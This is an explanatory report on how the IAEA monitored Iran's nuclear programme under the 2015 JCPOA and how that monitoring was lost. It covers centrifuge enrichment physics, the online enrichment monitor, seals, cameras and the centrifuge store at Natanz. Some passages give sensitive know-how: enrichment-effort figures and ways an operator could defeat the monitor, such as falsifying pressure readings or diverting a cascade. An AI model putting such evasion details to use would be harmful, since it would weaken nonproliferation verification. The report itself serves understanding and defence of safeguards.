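# Continuous monitoring of Iran's nuclear programme under the 2015 nuclear deal, and how it was lost

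## Iran's enrichment programme, the 2015 deal and the inspectors' legal powers

Iran concluded the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), an agreement on its nuclear programme, in July 2015 with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. Iran accepted limits on how much uranium it could enrich and to what level, and let inspectors watch the work more closely than ordinary nuclear inspection allows. In return, the other parties lifted sanctions. The inspectors came from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna, which checks nuclear programmes around the world. The UN Security Council asked the agency, which was not a party to the deal, to verify that Iran kept to it. For five years the agency had instruments on the pipes, seals on the stores, cameras in the workshops and daily access to the main plants. Iran stopped most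 of this in February 2021, and the agency removed its remaining JCPOA equipment in June 2022. Since Israel and the United States bombed the plants in June 2025, the agency has been unable to verify how much enriched uranium Iran holds or where it is.

### How centrifuges enrich uranium

Natural uranium is almost entirely the isotope U-238. Only 0.7 percent is U-235, the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction, and enrichment raises that share. A conversion plant first turns uranium ore concentrate (yellowcake) into uranium hexafluoride, or UF6, which becomes a gas when gently heated. Operators feed the gas into a centrifuge, a tall cylinder that spins at very high speed. A UF6 molecule containing U-238 is just under 1 percent heavier than one containing U-235, so the spinning pushes more of the heavier molecules towards the wall and leaves the gas near the axis very slightly richer in U-235.

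A single centrifuge enriches uranium only slightly, so operators pipe centrifuges together into cascades, in which each stage passes its richer gas forward and its poorer gas back. The cascade yields an enriched product and a waste stream, called tails. The same kind of centrifuge can make reactor fuel or bomb material, depending on how far the operator enriches the uranium, as the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, explains.

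Most of the effort in enriching uranium comes at the beginning, when most of the U-238 is removed. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, 7 are U-235 and 993 are U-238. To reach 3.67 percent U-235, a level suitable for power-reactor fuel and the ceiling under the JCPOA, a plant has to remove about 809 of the U-238 atoms. Going on to 60 percent means removing about 179 more, and going from there to 90 percent, roughly weapons grade, means removing only about 4 more.

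Engineers measure the effort more exactly in separative work units. If a plant turns a mass F of feed into P of product and T of tails, with U-235 shares f, p and t, the work is

P·V(p) + T·V(t) − F·V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) · ln(x / (1 − x)).

Producing a kilogram of 90 percent uranium takes about 193 units of enrichment work from natural uranium, 52 from gas already at 3.67 percent, 16 from 20 percent and 4 from 60 percent. So 73 percent of the work is done by the time the uranium reaches 3.67 percent, and 98 percent by the time it reaches 60. The Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) describes 60 percent as "a short, technical step" from 90. The work figures assume that the plant discards its tails at 0.3 percent when it starts from natural uranium, and that it runs them down to the natural 0.7 percent and reuses them when it starts from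 enriched gas.

Producing low-enriched uranium already does part of the work of reaching weapons grade, which is why the deal capped the stock as well as the enrichment level. The IAEA measures the risk in significant quantities. One significant quantity is the approximate amount of material from which the agency cannot rule out a bomb. For highly enriched uranium (20 percent or more), it is 25 kg of contained U-235, or about 42 kg of uranium at 60 percent. The JCPOA allowed Iran 300 kg of UF6 at 3.67 percent. Excluding the fluorine, this is 202.8 kg of uranium, according to the Congressional Research Service, and it contains about 7.4 kg of U-235. Even without losses, further enriching the whole permitted stock would have yielded less than a third of a significant quantity.

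### The main sites

Natanz, the centre of the programme, had a commercial-scale Fuel Enrichment Plant and a pilot plant where Iran tested newer centrifuges. Under the deal, it was the only place where Iran could enrich, using 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges, the oldest type. Surplus centrifuges went into monitored storage in one of its halls.

Iran told the agency about Fordow, a smaller enrichment plant under a mountain, only in September 2009, when construction was already under way. Under the JCPOA, Fordow became a research centre with no uranium in it. Iran could keep up to 1,044 IR-1 centrifuges there, some of them for separating stable isotopes of other elements.

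The conversion facility at Isfahan made UF6 from ore concentrate, and neighbouring plants made fuel. In later years, Iran kept UF6 enriched to 20 and 60 percent in a tunnel complex there.

The other route to a bomb was plutonium. At Arak, Iran was building a heavy-water reactor (the agency now calls it Khondab) whose spent fuel would have contained plutonium well suited to weapons. Under the JCPOA, Iran removed the reactor's core vessel and made it unusable. It also agreed to rebuild the reactor to a design that would produce little plutonium, and to ship the spent fuel abroad. The Congressional Research Service knows of no evidence that Iran has had a plant for extracting plutonium, and most of the monitoring effort went into uranium.

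### What Iran owed the inspectors

Iran's duties came from three sources with different legal force, and the differences decided what survived when Iran began to withdraw.

The basis of the inspectors' legal powers is the safeguards agreement that Iran must maintain as a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The agreement, published by the IAEA as *The Text of the Agreement between Iran and the Agency* (1974), entered into force on 15 May 1974 and lasts as long as Iran stays in the treaty. Iran must report all its nuclear material, describe the design of each facility that handles it, and let inspectors check both. Iran has declared 22 facilities and one smaller location, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). Inspectors can weigh and sample uranium at these sites and compare the results with Iran's records.

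Iran's safeguards agreement with the agency works better for checking nuclear material that Iran has declared than for finding material it has hidden. In principle the agreement covers both, and the agency's director general can call for a special inspection beyond the declared sites, possibly with the approval of the agency's board. But the agency acknowledges that its tools for finding undeclared work under such an agreement are limited. The agreement also gives inspectors no right to count centrifuge parts, such as rotor tubes, because they contain no uranium.

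Inspectors would have no right of access without the safeguards agreement, which Iran cannot lawfully suspend. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, called it "the sole legally binding treaty" between Iran and the agency on safeguards (UN News, 2025). In their joint statement to the board, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (Farrey, 2026), France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States hold that Iran cannot suspend the agreement under any circumstances. Iran replies that the agreement has no rules for wartime, and told the agency in February 2026 that normal implementation was "legally untenable and materially impracticable". Iran's legal obligation has therefore not been enough to secure access for inspectors.

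The Additional Protocol obliges a state to declare more of its nuclear activity, including work that involves no nuclear material, and gives inspectors "complementary access" to places beyond the declared facilities. Iran signed it in December 2003 but never ratified it. According to the IAEA (2025), Iran applied it voluntarily until February 2006, resumed provisionally on 16 January 2016, and stopped on 23 February 2021. Since then Iran has sent no updated declarations and the agency has had no complementary access. Inspectors could still check the uranium Iran had declared, but could no longer give credible assurance that Iran had no other uranium.

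Modified Code 3.1, which accompanied the protocol, requires a state to hand over design information as soon as it decides to build a nuclear facility. The older rule required it only 180 days before nuclear material arrived, by which time a plant could be nearly complete. Iran accepted the modified rule in 2003, went back to the older one in 2007, and relied on that change to defend its silence about Fordow.

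Unlike the protocol, the code is part of the detailed arrangements under the safeguards agreement, which Iran can change only together with the agency. The agency therefore regards the code as binding, even though Iran stopped applying both the code and the protocol in February 2021. It has been less clear how serious a breach this is. In 2009 the agency's legal adviser found that withholding reactor designs was "inconsistent with" Iran's obligations, but thought it hard to conclude that this alone violated the safeguards agreement.

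Iran's fourth enrichment plant shows the effect of losing continuous monitoring. Iran announced the plant, at Isfahan, on 12 June 2025. Inspectors were due there the next day, when the bombing began. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the IAEA still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it holds nuclear material.

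The JCPOA added measures that the other two sources did not provide: instruments that measured enrichment around the clock, electronic seals that reported their status, daily access to Natanz and Fordow, and a running count of ore concentrate and centrifuge parts. These measures also had the weakest legal basis of the three. The deal's technical annex, *Annex I*, published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), refers to Iran's "voluntary commitments" in its own enrichment plan, and in 2021 Iran called the measures it was dropping "voluntary transparency measures". The main text also recorded Iran's position that it would treat renewed sanctions as grounds to stop performing its commitments "in whole or in part". Iran cited that passage after the United States left the deal in 2018.

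The wording of the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231* (2015) suggests that the JCPOA's extra monitoring measures were not compulsory. The Council "endorses" the JCPOA, "urges" its full implementation and "requests" the agency to verify it. It uses the binding verb "decides" largely for sanctions, including the snapback procedure, which allowed a participant to restore the earlier UN resolutions without facing a veto. When Iran withdrew from the extra measures in February 2021, it could say that it was still honouring the safeguards agreement, and inspectors continued to visit the enrichment plants until June 2025. But they could no longer monitor the plants between visits, or track uranium before it reached a declared plant and centrifuges before they were installed in a cascade.

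### Limits and durations

The periods in Annex I run from Implementation Day, 16 January 2016, unless the annex states otherwise. The ten-year terms would have ended in January 2026 and the longest in January 2041.

| Limit or monitoring measure | Duration | Paragraphs |
|---|---|---|
| No more than 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges enriching at Natanz, in at most 30 cascades | 10 years | 27 |
| Enrichment level of at most 3.67 percent | 15 years | 28 |
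| Enriched uranium stock of at most 300 kg of UF6 at 3.67 percent, or the equivalent | 15 years | 56 |
| No enrichment and no nuclear material at Fordow; regular access, daily on request | 15 years | 45, 51 |
| Natanz as the only enrichment site; regular access, daily on request | 15 years | 71–72 |
| No extraction of plutonium or uranium from spent fuel, apart from medical and industrial isotope work | 15 years | 18–20 |
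| Continuous monitoring of stored centrifuges and equipment | 15 years | 70 |
| Online enrichment measurement, electronic seals, 130 to 150 designated inspectors | 15 years or longer | 67 |
| Inventory and surveillance of rotor tubes and bellows, the centrifuge's spinning cylinders and their flexible joints | 20 years | 79–80 |
| Monitoring of all uranium ore concentrate | 25 years | 68–69 |
| Provisional application of the Additional Protocol | Until ratification | 64 |
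| Modified Code 3.1 | As long as the safeguards agreement | 65 |
| Ban on listed work useful for designing a nuclear explosive | No end date | 82 |

The deal's cap on centrifuges was due to end in 2026, allowing Iran to enrich uranium with more of them. Inspectors would have monitored new rotors for another ten years and uranium ore for another fifteen. Resolution 2231 was due to expire earlier, in October 2025, ten years after the deal's Adoption Day, and snapback would have expired with it.

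### Continuity of knowledge

Much of the table depends on what inspectors call continuity of knowledge. If a restaurant owner counts 400 bottles in her cellar, puts a numbered seal on the only door and points a camera at it, she can still rely on that count a month later, provided the seal is intact and the recording has no gaps. The locked cellar and its seal are containment, the camera is surveillance, and the unbroken record they produce together is the continuity. Neither the seal nor the camera counts the bottles, so they would not correct a mistake in her first count.

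If the camera fails for three days and someone cuts the seal, she can count the bottles again and open a few to check that nobody has refilled them with something cheaper. This takes an afternoon, but afterwards she again knows what is there. The problem is harder at a winery that fills new bottles every day, because a new count shows how many bottles are in the cellar now, but not how many the staff filled and drove away while the camera was off.

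Inspectors in Iran can weigh and sample a cylinder of UF6 again, provided they can reach it. They have no similar way to account for centrifuges that left a workshop unobserved, and in June 2026 the agency reported that its broken record of centrifuge production "cannot be restored". Time matters for uranium too, and agency guidelines call for monthly checks on highly enriched material.

### Timeline

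The dates up to June 2026 follow the Congressional Research Service and the IAEA.

- 14 July 2015: Iran and its negotiating partners conclude the JCPOA. The Security Council endorses it six days later.
- 16 January 2016: Implementation Day. UN sanctions end and Iran begins applying the Additional Protocol.
- 8 May 2018: The United States announces its withdrawal.
- July 2019: The agency begins verifying Iranian activities beyond the deal's limits.
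- 23 February 2021: Iran stops the JCPOA's monitoring measures, the Additional Protocol and Modified Code 3.1.
- June 2022: At Iran's request, the agency removes its JCPOA surveillance and monitoring equipment.
- 12 June 2025: The agency's board finds Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement.
- 13–24 June 2025: Israel attacks Iranian nuclear sites, and the United States joins on 22 June. Inspections stop.
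- 27 September 2025: Snapback restores the earlier UN resolutions.
- 28 February 2026: The United States and Israel attack again, and the agency halts the verification work it had resumed.
- 9 September 2026: The board votes 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).
- 19 November 2026: Four Western governments press Iran to readmit inspectors to the bombed sites, as Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*.

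## How the online monitor measured uranium enrichment

The JCPOA capped enrichment at 3.67 percent, so the IAEA needed a quick way to check that Iran was keeping to the limit. Inspectors at Natanz had been taking samples and shipping them to the agency's laboratories in Austria, and a result could take three weeks or longer, according to the IAEA. Shortly before Implementation Day in January 2016, the agency fitted an Online Enrichment Monitor (OLEM) to pipes at the Fuel Enrichment Plant. It measured the gas's enrichment around the clock, and inspectors could read the result on site. Natanz was the first plant to have one, according to Nuclear News' *IAEA, PNNL test new uranium enrichment monitor* (2026). Laboratory analysis was more precise, so the agency kept taking some samples.

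### From gamma rays to an enrichment level

As U-235 decays, it gives off gamma rays, which are similar to X-rays, at energies that identify the isotope. The strongest has an energy of 186 thousand electronvolts (keV), and U-238 emits nothing at that energy. The number of 186 keV gamma rays coming out of a pipe therefore shows how much U-235 is inside. OLEM detects them with a sodium iodide crystal. Each gamma ray that the crystal absorbs produces a flash of light, and gamma rays with more energy produce brighter flashes. The electronics count the flashes and sort them by brightness.

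The count alone does not give the enrichment level. If the operator doubled the amount of gas in the pipe, the count would double too, even though the share of U-235 was the same. OLEM therefore has sensors for pressure and temperature as well, and its computer uses them to calculate the density of the gas. March-Leuba, Garner and colleagues (2016), in *On Line Enrichment Monitor (OLEM) UF6 Tests for 1.5” Sch40 SS Pipe*, combine the measurements in one formula:

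E = K · (R − B) / ρ

Here E is the enrichment level in percent, R is the counts per second, B is the part of R that does not come from the gas, and ρ is the density of the UF6 in kilograms per cubic metre. The constant K depends on the pipe and the detector, and engineers have to measure it. For instance, a thicker pipe wall absorbs more gamma rays, so each one that gets through corresponds to more uranium.

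March-Leuba and colleagues tested the instrument at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. For a steel pipe with a nominal diameter of 1.5 inches, one of their values for K is 0.2114. At 25 °C and a pressure of 40 torr, about a twentieth of atmospheric pressure, UF6 has a density of about 0.757 kg per cubic metre. The formula then gives these results:

| Net counts per second (R − B) | Gas density (kg/m³) | Enrichment level |
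|---|---|---|
| 13.15 | 0.757 | 3.67 percent |
| 16.12 (22.6 percent more) | 0.757 | 4.5 percent |
| 13.15 | 0.681 (10 percent less) | 4.1 percent |
| 16.12 (22.6 percent more) | 0.928 (22.6 percent more) | 3.67 percent |

At constant density, a count 22.6 percent above that for 3.67 percent gas means the plant is enriching to 4.5 percent. If the count stays the same while the density falls by 10 percent, less gas is giving off the same radiation, so the enrichment level must have risen from 3.67 percent to about 4.1 percent. If count and density rise together, the pipe holds more gas.

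The pressure reading matters as much as the count. Anyone who could make the pressure sensor read 11 percent too high could pass off 4.1 percent gas as 3.67 percent gas without touching the detector. The IAEA says it put all the components in sealed boxes, ran the cables between them through special tubing, and used a paint that would show any attempt to tamper. The monitor could run on batteries. A computer in a sealed cabinet at the plant stored the results and encrypted the data it sent out.

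### Why the monitor sits after the pump

Several cascades release their enriched gas into a shared pipe, the header, where the pressure is only a few torr. A pump then compresses the gas to about 40 torr and sends it to the collection cylinders. OLEM measures the gas after the pump, where each stretch of pipe holds roughly ten times as much uranium as the same length of header.

The extra gas makes the measurement much more precise. Radioactive decay is random, so the count varies even if nothing in the pipe changes. In the Oak Ridge laboratory, the background in the same energy range was about 20 counts per second. At 40 torr, the pressure after the pump, 3.67 percent gas adds about 13 counts per second, and random variation over ten minutes makes the calculated enrichment uncertain by about 0.07 percentage points. At 3 torr, the pressure before the pump, the gas would add only about one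 count per second, and the uncertainty would be about 0.7 points. A ten-minute measurement could therefore easily detect the 0.83-point difference between 3.67 and 4.5 percent after the pump, but not before it.

Measuring on the high-pressure side, after the pump, also raises fewer objections from operators, who treat the pressure inside their cascades as confidential. OLEM can therefore use the agency's own pressure sensor, or a device that reads the operator's gauge. It also goes outside the cascade hall, which makes it easier to install and maintain (Lebrun, Moeslinger and colleagues, 2016, *Enrichment Measurement with the On-Line Enrichment Monitor (OLEM)*). But the pressure after the pump jumps whenever staff connect or disconnect a cylinder.

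### Separating the gas from the background

Some of the radiation that reaches the detector comes from other uranium in the room, and some comes from solid uranium compounds that UF6 leaves on the inside of the pipe. The U-235 in these deposits emits gamma rays at the same energy as the U-235 in the gas, so the detector cannot distinguish the two. Smith, Jarman and colleagues, in *Modeling and Analysis Methods for an On-Line Enrichment Monitor*, describe this as the key difficulty in measuring enrichment through a pipe.

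OLEM uses changes in pressure to separate the gas's signal from the background. The signal from the gas rises and falls with its density, while the signal from the walls and the room stays the same. For example, if the detector registers 33.2 counts per second at 40 torr and 26.6 at 20 torr, removing half the gas has lowered the count by 6.6. Removing the other half would lower it by another 6.6, so the remaining 20 counts per second must be background. In practice, the software fits a straight line to many ten-minute measurements. The line's value at zero density gives the background, and the slope gives the enrichment level. The pressure jumps when cylinders are changed, which provides the variation this method needs.

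If the pressure hardly changes, the software cannot fit a line. Engineers can then start from the enrichment level that the operator declares, calculate how many counts such gas should produce, and treat the rest as background. But the calibration then depends on the operator's own figure. If the operator declared 3.67 percent while running at 4.5 percent, the software would add about three counts per second to the background and keep showing 3.67 percent. Inspectors can prevent this by taking a sample for laboratory analysis when they calibrate the monitor.

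The background can also change while the monitor is running, for example if someone parks a full cylinder near the pipe. The software can partly correct for this by measuring gamma rays between 250 and 400 keV, above the main lines of U-235, because an increase in them means more radiation from the surroundings. Deposits can also build up, and a prototype successor to OLEM deals with them more directly. According to Nuclear News, it measures the gas and the deposits separately, using an array of detectors with two collimators, which are shields that limit the directions from which gamma rays can reach a detector.

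### The Oak Ridge tests

From 4 to 15 August 2014, March-Leuba and colleagues pumped UF6 around a closed loop that included a section of the 1.5-inch pipe. They used natural uranium at 0.71 percent and gas enriched to 2.97, 4.62, 6.0 and 93.7 percent, at pressures between 6 and 57 torr. The detector recorded the radiation in ten-minute samples, which the team averaged over each period of steady pressure. They calculated the constant K from the 4.62 percent gas, which gave the most consistent data, and used the other four to check it.

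The software can count the recorded radiation in several ways. Counting over a wider range of energies includes more gamma rays from U-235, such as a weaker group at 143 keV, but also more background. The team left out the strong X-rays around 100 keV because their number depends on the total amount of uranium as well as the amount of U-235.

The uncertainty in the table below is the team's figure for K. The last column shows the result of applying each constant to the team's counts for 6.0 percent gas at 57 torr.

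| How the software counts | Uncertainty of K | Result for 6.0 percent gas |
|---|---|---|
| The 186 keV peak, less a sloping background drawn beneath it | 1.3 percent | 6.0 percent |
| Everything from 165 to 220 keV | 2.2 percent | 5.6 percent |
| A wider range that includes the 143 keV peak | 2.3 percent | 5.5 percent |
| A curve fitted to five U-235 peaks and a sloping background | 2.6 percent | 5.9 percent |

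A fifth method used the wider range with a background that the user entered by hand, and gave the same result for this gas. March-Leuba and colleagues judged K to be consistent across all the enrichment levels and pressures. But the two methods that count everything in a range gave results 7 to 9 percent too low for the 6.0 percent gas, well outside the stated uncertainty. The pressure reading was accurate to about 1 torr, which at 57 torr would account for an error of less than 2 percent.

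The same 1 torr error matters much more at low pressure. The 93.7 percent gas was at 6 to 15 torr, where such an error changes the result by 7 to 16 percent. Partly for this reason, the team left these data out of its main comparison. The tests also showed that pressure is an imperfect guide to the amount of UF6. Some of the UF6 slowly reacted, probably with traces of moisture, to form hydrogen fluoride. There was too little hydrogen fluoride to affect the results, but any gas other than UF6 raises the pressure in a pipe without adding uranium, which makes the enrichment level look lower than it is.

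To test how well the software removes the background, the team also simulated 100 hours of measurements on gas enriched to 5 percent. The background jumped in one case and rose and fell in a wave in the other. The software returned averages between 4.98 and 5.01 percent, and individual results varied by less than 1 percent of their value. However, the simulated pressure swept from 10 to 50 torr over ten hours, which gave the software much more variation to use than a steadily running plant might. A trial of a related Los Alamos instrument at a working plant in Capenhurst, England, also went well, though its readings sometimes jumped by about 2 percent of their value, according to *Field Trial of LANL On-Line Advanced Enrichment Monitor for UF6 GCEP*.

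OLEM could reliably distinguish gas enriched to 4.5 percent from gas at the 3.67 percent limit. Even a 9 percent underestimate would have given a reading of 4.1 percent for the 4.5 percent gas, still above the limit. If the reading had been 3.8 percent, the agency would have needed a laboratory sample to settle whether Iran had broken the limit.

### Earlier monitors

Inspectors used the agency's previous instrument, the Continuous Enrichment Monitor (CEMO), as a simple go/no-go test of whether a plant was making low-enriched or highly enriched uranium. It could tell gas at about 4 percent from gas above 20 percent, according to *New generation enrichment monitoring technology for gas centrifuge enrichment plants* (2008), a Los Alamos National Laboratory paper. This was useful for ordinary safeguards, but an alarm set at 20 percent would not have gone off when Iran went from 3.67 to 4.5 percent.

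CEMO counted the same 186 keV gamma rays as OLEM, but it measured the gas before the pump, at pressures of roughly one to a few torr. Unlike OLEM, it needed a radioactive source to determine the pressure. It sent X-rays from a small piece of radioactive cadmium through the pipe and measured how many the gas absorbed. Half of the cadmium decays in 1.27 years, so technicians had to replace it periodically and recalibrate the instrument.

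Urenco, the European company whose plants hosted the trials, reported good results. *Developments in Safeguards as Applicable to Urenco's Enrichment Plants* (Baker, Dekker and colleagues, 1994) describes eight detectors that had monitored eight cascades at Capenhurst since July 1992. The detectors confirmed that the cascades were making low-enriched uranium and registered each interruption in the flow of gas. Urenco was most concerned about false alarms, which would have taken up its time and raised doubts about how it was using the plant.

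Deposits in the pipe interfered with the measurements from one of the eight detectors. Technicians had installed it on an empty cascade, before any UF6 had gone through the pipe. Once the cascade was running, the signal from the deposits grew to more than twice the signal from the gas, and the technicians had to change the calibration. The low pressure made the problem worse because the pipe held little gas to produce a signal.

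OLEM's designers could also draw on experience from a disarmament programme. Over 20 years, Russia diluted 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium from Soviet weapons into fuel for American power stations, and gamma-ray monitors checked the enrichment level. Inspectors had to visit to collect the data, according to Physics Today's *Experts say Iran nuclear agreement is sufficiently verifiable* (2015). OLEM's designers intended it to run unattended and send its data remotely.

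In Iran, the monitor communicated only within the site. An agency report quoted by Rauf (2020) describes monitors and seals that "communicate their status within nuclear sites" to inspectors. Writing early in the coronavirus pandemic, when travel restrictions threatened inspections, Rauf, a former head of verification and security policy at the agency, stressed how much it could monitor remotely. But a reader comment below his article pointed out that inspectors still had to reach Natanz, because the enrichment monitors communicated only on site.

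### Natanz in July 2019

Iran announced its move beyond 3.67 percent enrichment before the monitors confirmed it. On 7 July 2019, it gave the agency new design information for the Fuel Enrichment Plant that listed an enrichment level of up to 5 percent. The next day, Iran told the agency that the plant's operators put the actual level at "about 4.5%", and the agency used its online monitors to verify that Iran was enriching above 3.67 percent, according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2019). Inspectors also took samples for analysis.

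The agency's public report gave no measured figure of its own. Three diplomats told Reuters that, in a closed meeting two days after the report, the agency told member states the level was 4.5 percent, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Iran loses patience*.

OLEM therefore let the agency confirm a violation that Iran had already announced, and do so on the day of the announcement, when a laboratory result might have taken until the end of the month. The change would have been easy to find even if Iran had said nothing. Under the conditions of the Oak Ridge tests, a rise from 3.67 to 4.5 percent is about twelve times the random variation in a single ten-minute measurement. Inspectors would have learned of it the next time they read the monitors, and the JCPOA allowed them into the plant every day.

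### Fordow and the pilot plant

Fordow had no such monitor under the JCPOA, as far as the agency's reports show. It didn't need one at first, because the deal banned nuclear material from the site, but Iran began enriching there in November 2019. In June 2022 the agency removed its JCPOA equipment, which consisted of 27 cameras, the OLEM at the Fuel Enrichment Plant and a flow meter at a heavy-water plant, according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2023). That list covers everything the agency had installed for the deal, and it includes no enrichment monitor at Fordow or at the Natanz pilot plant.

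Iran enriched uranium to 20 and 60 percent at those two plants, and to no more than 5 percent at the Fuel Enrichment Plant. OLEM therefore covered the plant with the largest output but not the lines that enriched uranium closest to weapons grade. Inspectors could still visit the other two plants and take samples. Fordow and the 60 percent line at Natanz received real-time monitors in 2023, according to a senior diplomat in a Reuters report carried in BE Digest's *Monitoring Equipment Returns to Only Some Iranian Sites*.

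### What OLEM could not detect

An enrichment monitor measures only the gas that passes through its pipe. It gives no information about undeclared plants, and it can miss activity inside a declared one. If an operator disconnected one cascade from the header and used it to make highly enriched uranium, collecting the product separately, the other cascades would still send 3.67 percent gas past the detector and the reading would stay normal. *A Robust and Flexible Design for GCEP Unattended Online Enrichment Monitoring*, a 2013 conference paper by the instrument's developers at Oak Ridge, acknowledges that OLEM would not directly detect this.

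Baker and colleagues had identified a similar gap with CEMO, since an operator could draw off gas between the cascades and the monitor. They recommended covering any outlet there with seals or cameras. A monitor on each cascade would leave fewer gaps than one on the shared header but cost more. Inspectors also need to walk through the cascade halls and compare the pipes with the declared design.

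OLEM cannot tell how much uranium a plant produces, either. If inspectors know the enrichment levels of the feed (f), the product (p) and the tails (t), they can calculate what share of the uranium ends up as product:

P / F = (f − t) / (p − t)

When a plant enriches natural uranium to 3.67 percent and leaves tails of 0.3 percent, about 12 percent of the uranium fed in becomes product. Feeding in 100 kg yields about 12 kg of product, and 1,000 kg yields about 122 kg. The enrichment readings are the same in both cases, so inspectors have to weigh the cylinders or measure the flow to find the quantity.

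The JCPOA limited Iran's stockpile of enriched uranium as well as the enrichment level, and Iran broke the stockpile limit first. Nuclear Engineering International reports that on 1 July 2019, a week before Iran exceeded the 3.67 percent enrichment limit, the agency verified a stockpile of 205 kg, just above the permitted 202.8 kg. All of that uranium could have passed OLEM at a normal enrichment level.

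Inspectors can also measure the quantity of uranium continuously. *The New Verification Approach Based on Continuous Collection and Analysis of Operational Data* (Vial, Ganzorig and colleagues, 2021) describes a system at Georges Besse II, a French plant, in which scales weigh every cylinder while it is filling or emptying. The inspectors' server receives the weights every ten minutes, together with enrichment measurements from the plant's own mass spectrometers. Software then checks that the uranium and the U-235 entering the plant match what comes out. If the operator connected an undeclared cylinder of natural uranium to make extra fuel-grade material, the enrichment level could stay normal, but the weights would no longer balance.

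The system let the IAEA cut its inspection days at the plant by 60 percent. The operator, the French authorities and two inspectorates worked from 2008 to 2020 to achieve this, and much of their effort went into protecting the plant from cyberattack and its technology from disclosure. Because the data come from the operator's own instruments, inspectors still arrive unannounced to check that the figures are genuine and to look around the cascade halls.

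## Seals, cameras and resident inspectors at Natanz and Fordow

Inspectors at Natanz and Fordow used seals, cameras and their own visits to detect changes that an enrichment monitor would miss, such as someone taking a centrifuge out of a store or connecting a new pipe in a cascade hall. They compared what they found with Iran's declarations.

### How the seals and cameras worked

The agency's most common seal is a numbered metal cap with unique markings on its inner surface. To check one, an inspector removes it, fits a replacement and takes the old cap back to Vienna, where staff compare the markings with their records, according to the IAEA's *Surveying Safeguarded Material 24/7*. The comparison can reveal tampering, but not when it happened, and it can't be made until the cap reaches Vienna.

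The JCPOA also allowed electronic seals, which inspectors could read on site. A loop of fibre-optic cable runs through whatever the seal protects and back to a control box, which sends pulses of light through the cable at short intervals. If anyone opens the loop, the box records the date, time and duration of the opening in encrypted memory. Hugh Chalmers, a verification researcher, told Physics Today that the box also registers where a fibre has broken, and that a loop can be up to a kilometre long.

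Plant staff may open an electronic seal themselves instead of waiting for an inspector each time they need a spare part. They declare what they did, and inspectors later compare the declaration with the seal's log. If staff declare one 40-minute opening and the log also shows one at night, the operator has to explain the second opening.

The seal cannot show what anyone did while it was open, so the agency links electronic seals to cameras. These take still pictures, which use less battery power than video and are easier to review. The interval between pictures ranges from one second to ten minutes or more. The agency sets short intervals in enrichment plants and longer ones in stores, where moving heavy items takes time. If a crane takes an hour to move something, a camera set to ten minutes will photograph it about six times. Software picks out the pictures in which something has moved,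 and inspectors check whether the movement fits the operator's account.

Each camera has its own batteries and a tamper-evident housing. Three layers of cryptography protect the pictures from forgery and unauthorized viewing.

### The surplus centrifuges in Hall B

The deal left Iran with between 12,000 and 14,000 more IR-1 centrifuges than it was allowed to use. SIPRI, a Stockholm research institute, says the number of IR-1s was cut from nearly 20,000 to about 6,100, while Iran Watch's *Beyond the IR-1* gives a starting figure of just over 18,000. Iran moved the surplus machines to Hall B of the Fuel Enrichment Plant at Natanz, along with all of that plant's more advanced IR-2m machines and two 164-machine test cascades from the pilot plant.

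The hall also held pipework, valves, vacuum pumps and frequency inverters, which supply the current that drives the centrifuges. Anyone setting up a secret plant would need this equipment as well as centrifuges. The last of Fordow's surplus arrived later, and the agency confirmed its removal to Natanz in January 2017, according to a statement by its director general reported by the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV (2017).

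Paragraph 70 of Annex I let the agency monitor the store continuously for 15 years, to verify that the machines stayed there unless Iran needed them as replacements. The agency keeps its detailed arrangements with each country confidential, so the number and position of the seals and cameras in Hall B are not public. Under the annex, Iran had to declare every rotor tube and bellows, including those inside existing centrifuges, and inspectors could number and count them. This prevented Iran from cheating by removing rotors and leaving the casings in place, which would look the same in a photograph.

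To remove a machine unnoticed, Iran would have had to get it past the seals and cameras and then hide the shortfall at the next count. Disabling the cameras would have left a gap in the record. Inspectors could then have checked for missing machines by recounting, because the hall held a fixed set of numbered items and no one was making new ones there.

Before Iran removed a failed machine from a cascade, the agency had to confirm the failure. Iran could then replace it with one machine of the same type from the storage hall. In the summer of 2016, Iran withdrew 96 IR-1s. If the hall had held 13,000 beforehand, inspectors should then have found 12,904 there, no more than 5,060 in the cascades and 96 confirmed failures. If Iran had taken 100 and declared 96, the hall would have been four machines short.

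The agency's quarterly reports gave the number of IR-1s that Iran had withdrawn since the previous report:

| IAEA report of | IR-1 centrifuges withdrawn |
|---|---|
| February 2016 | 0 |
| May 2016 | 0 |
| September 2016 | 96 |
| November 2016 | 48 |
| February 2017 | 124 |
| June 2017 | 48 |
| August 2017 | 57 |
| November 2017 | 16 |
| February 2018 | 20 |
| May 2018 | 0 |
| August 2018 | 34 |

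The total is 443 in a little over two and a half years, or about 3 percent of the working machines a year. At that rate the store would have lasted roughly 70 years. Iran could build new IR-1s only if the stock fell to 500, so building any while the stock was larger would have been a breach. The agency reported no such production in 2016.

The IAEA also tracked much smaller movements. In 2016 Iran took two IR-1 rotors from the store to a monitored workshop for tests in separating stable isotopes, which the deal allowed. The agency recorded the transfer and verified that the tests began on 7 June.

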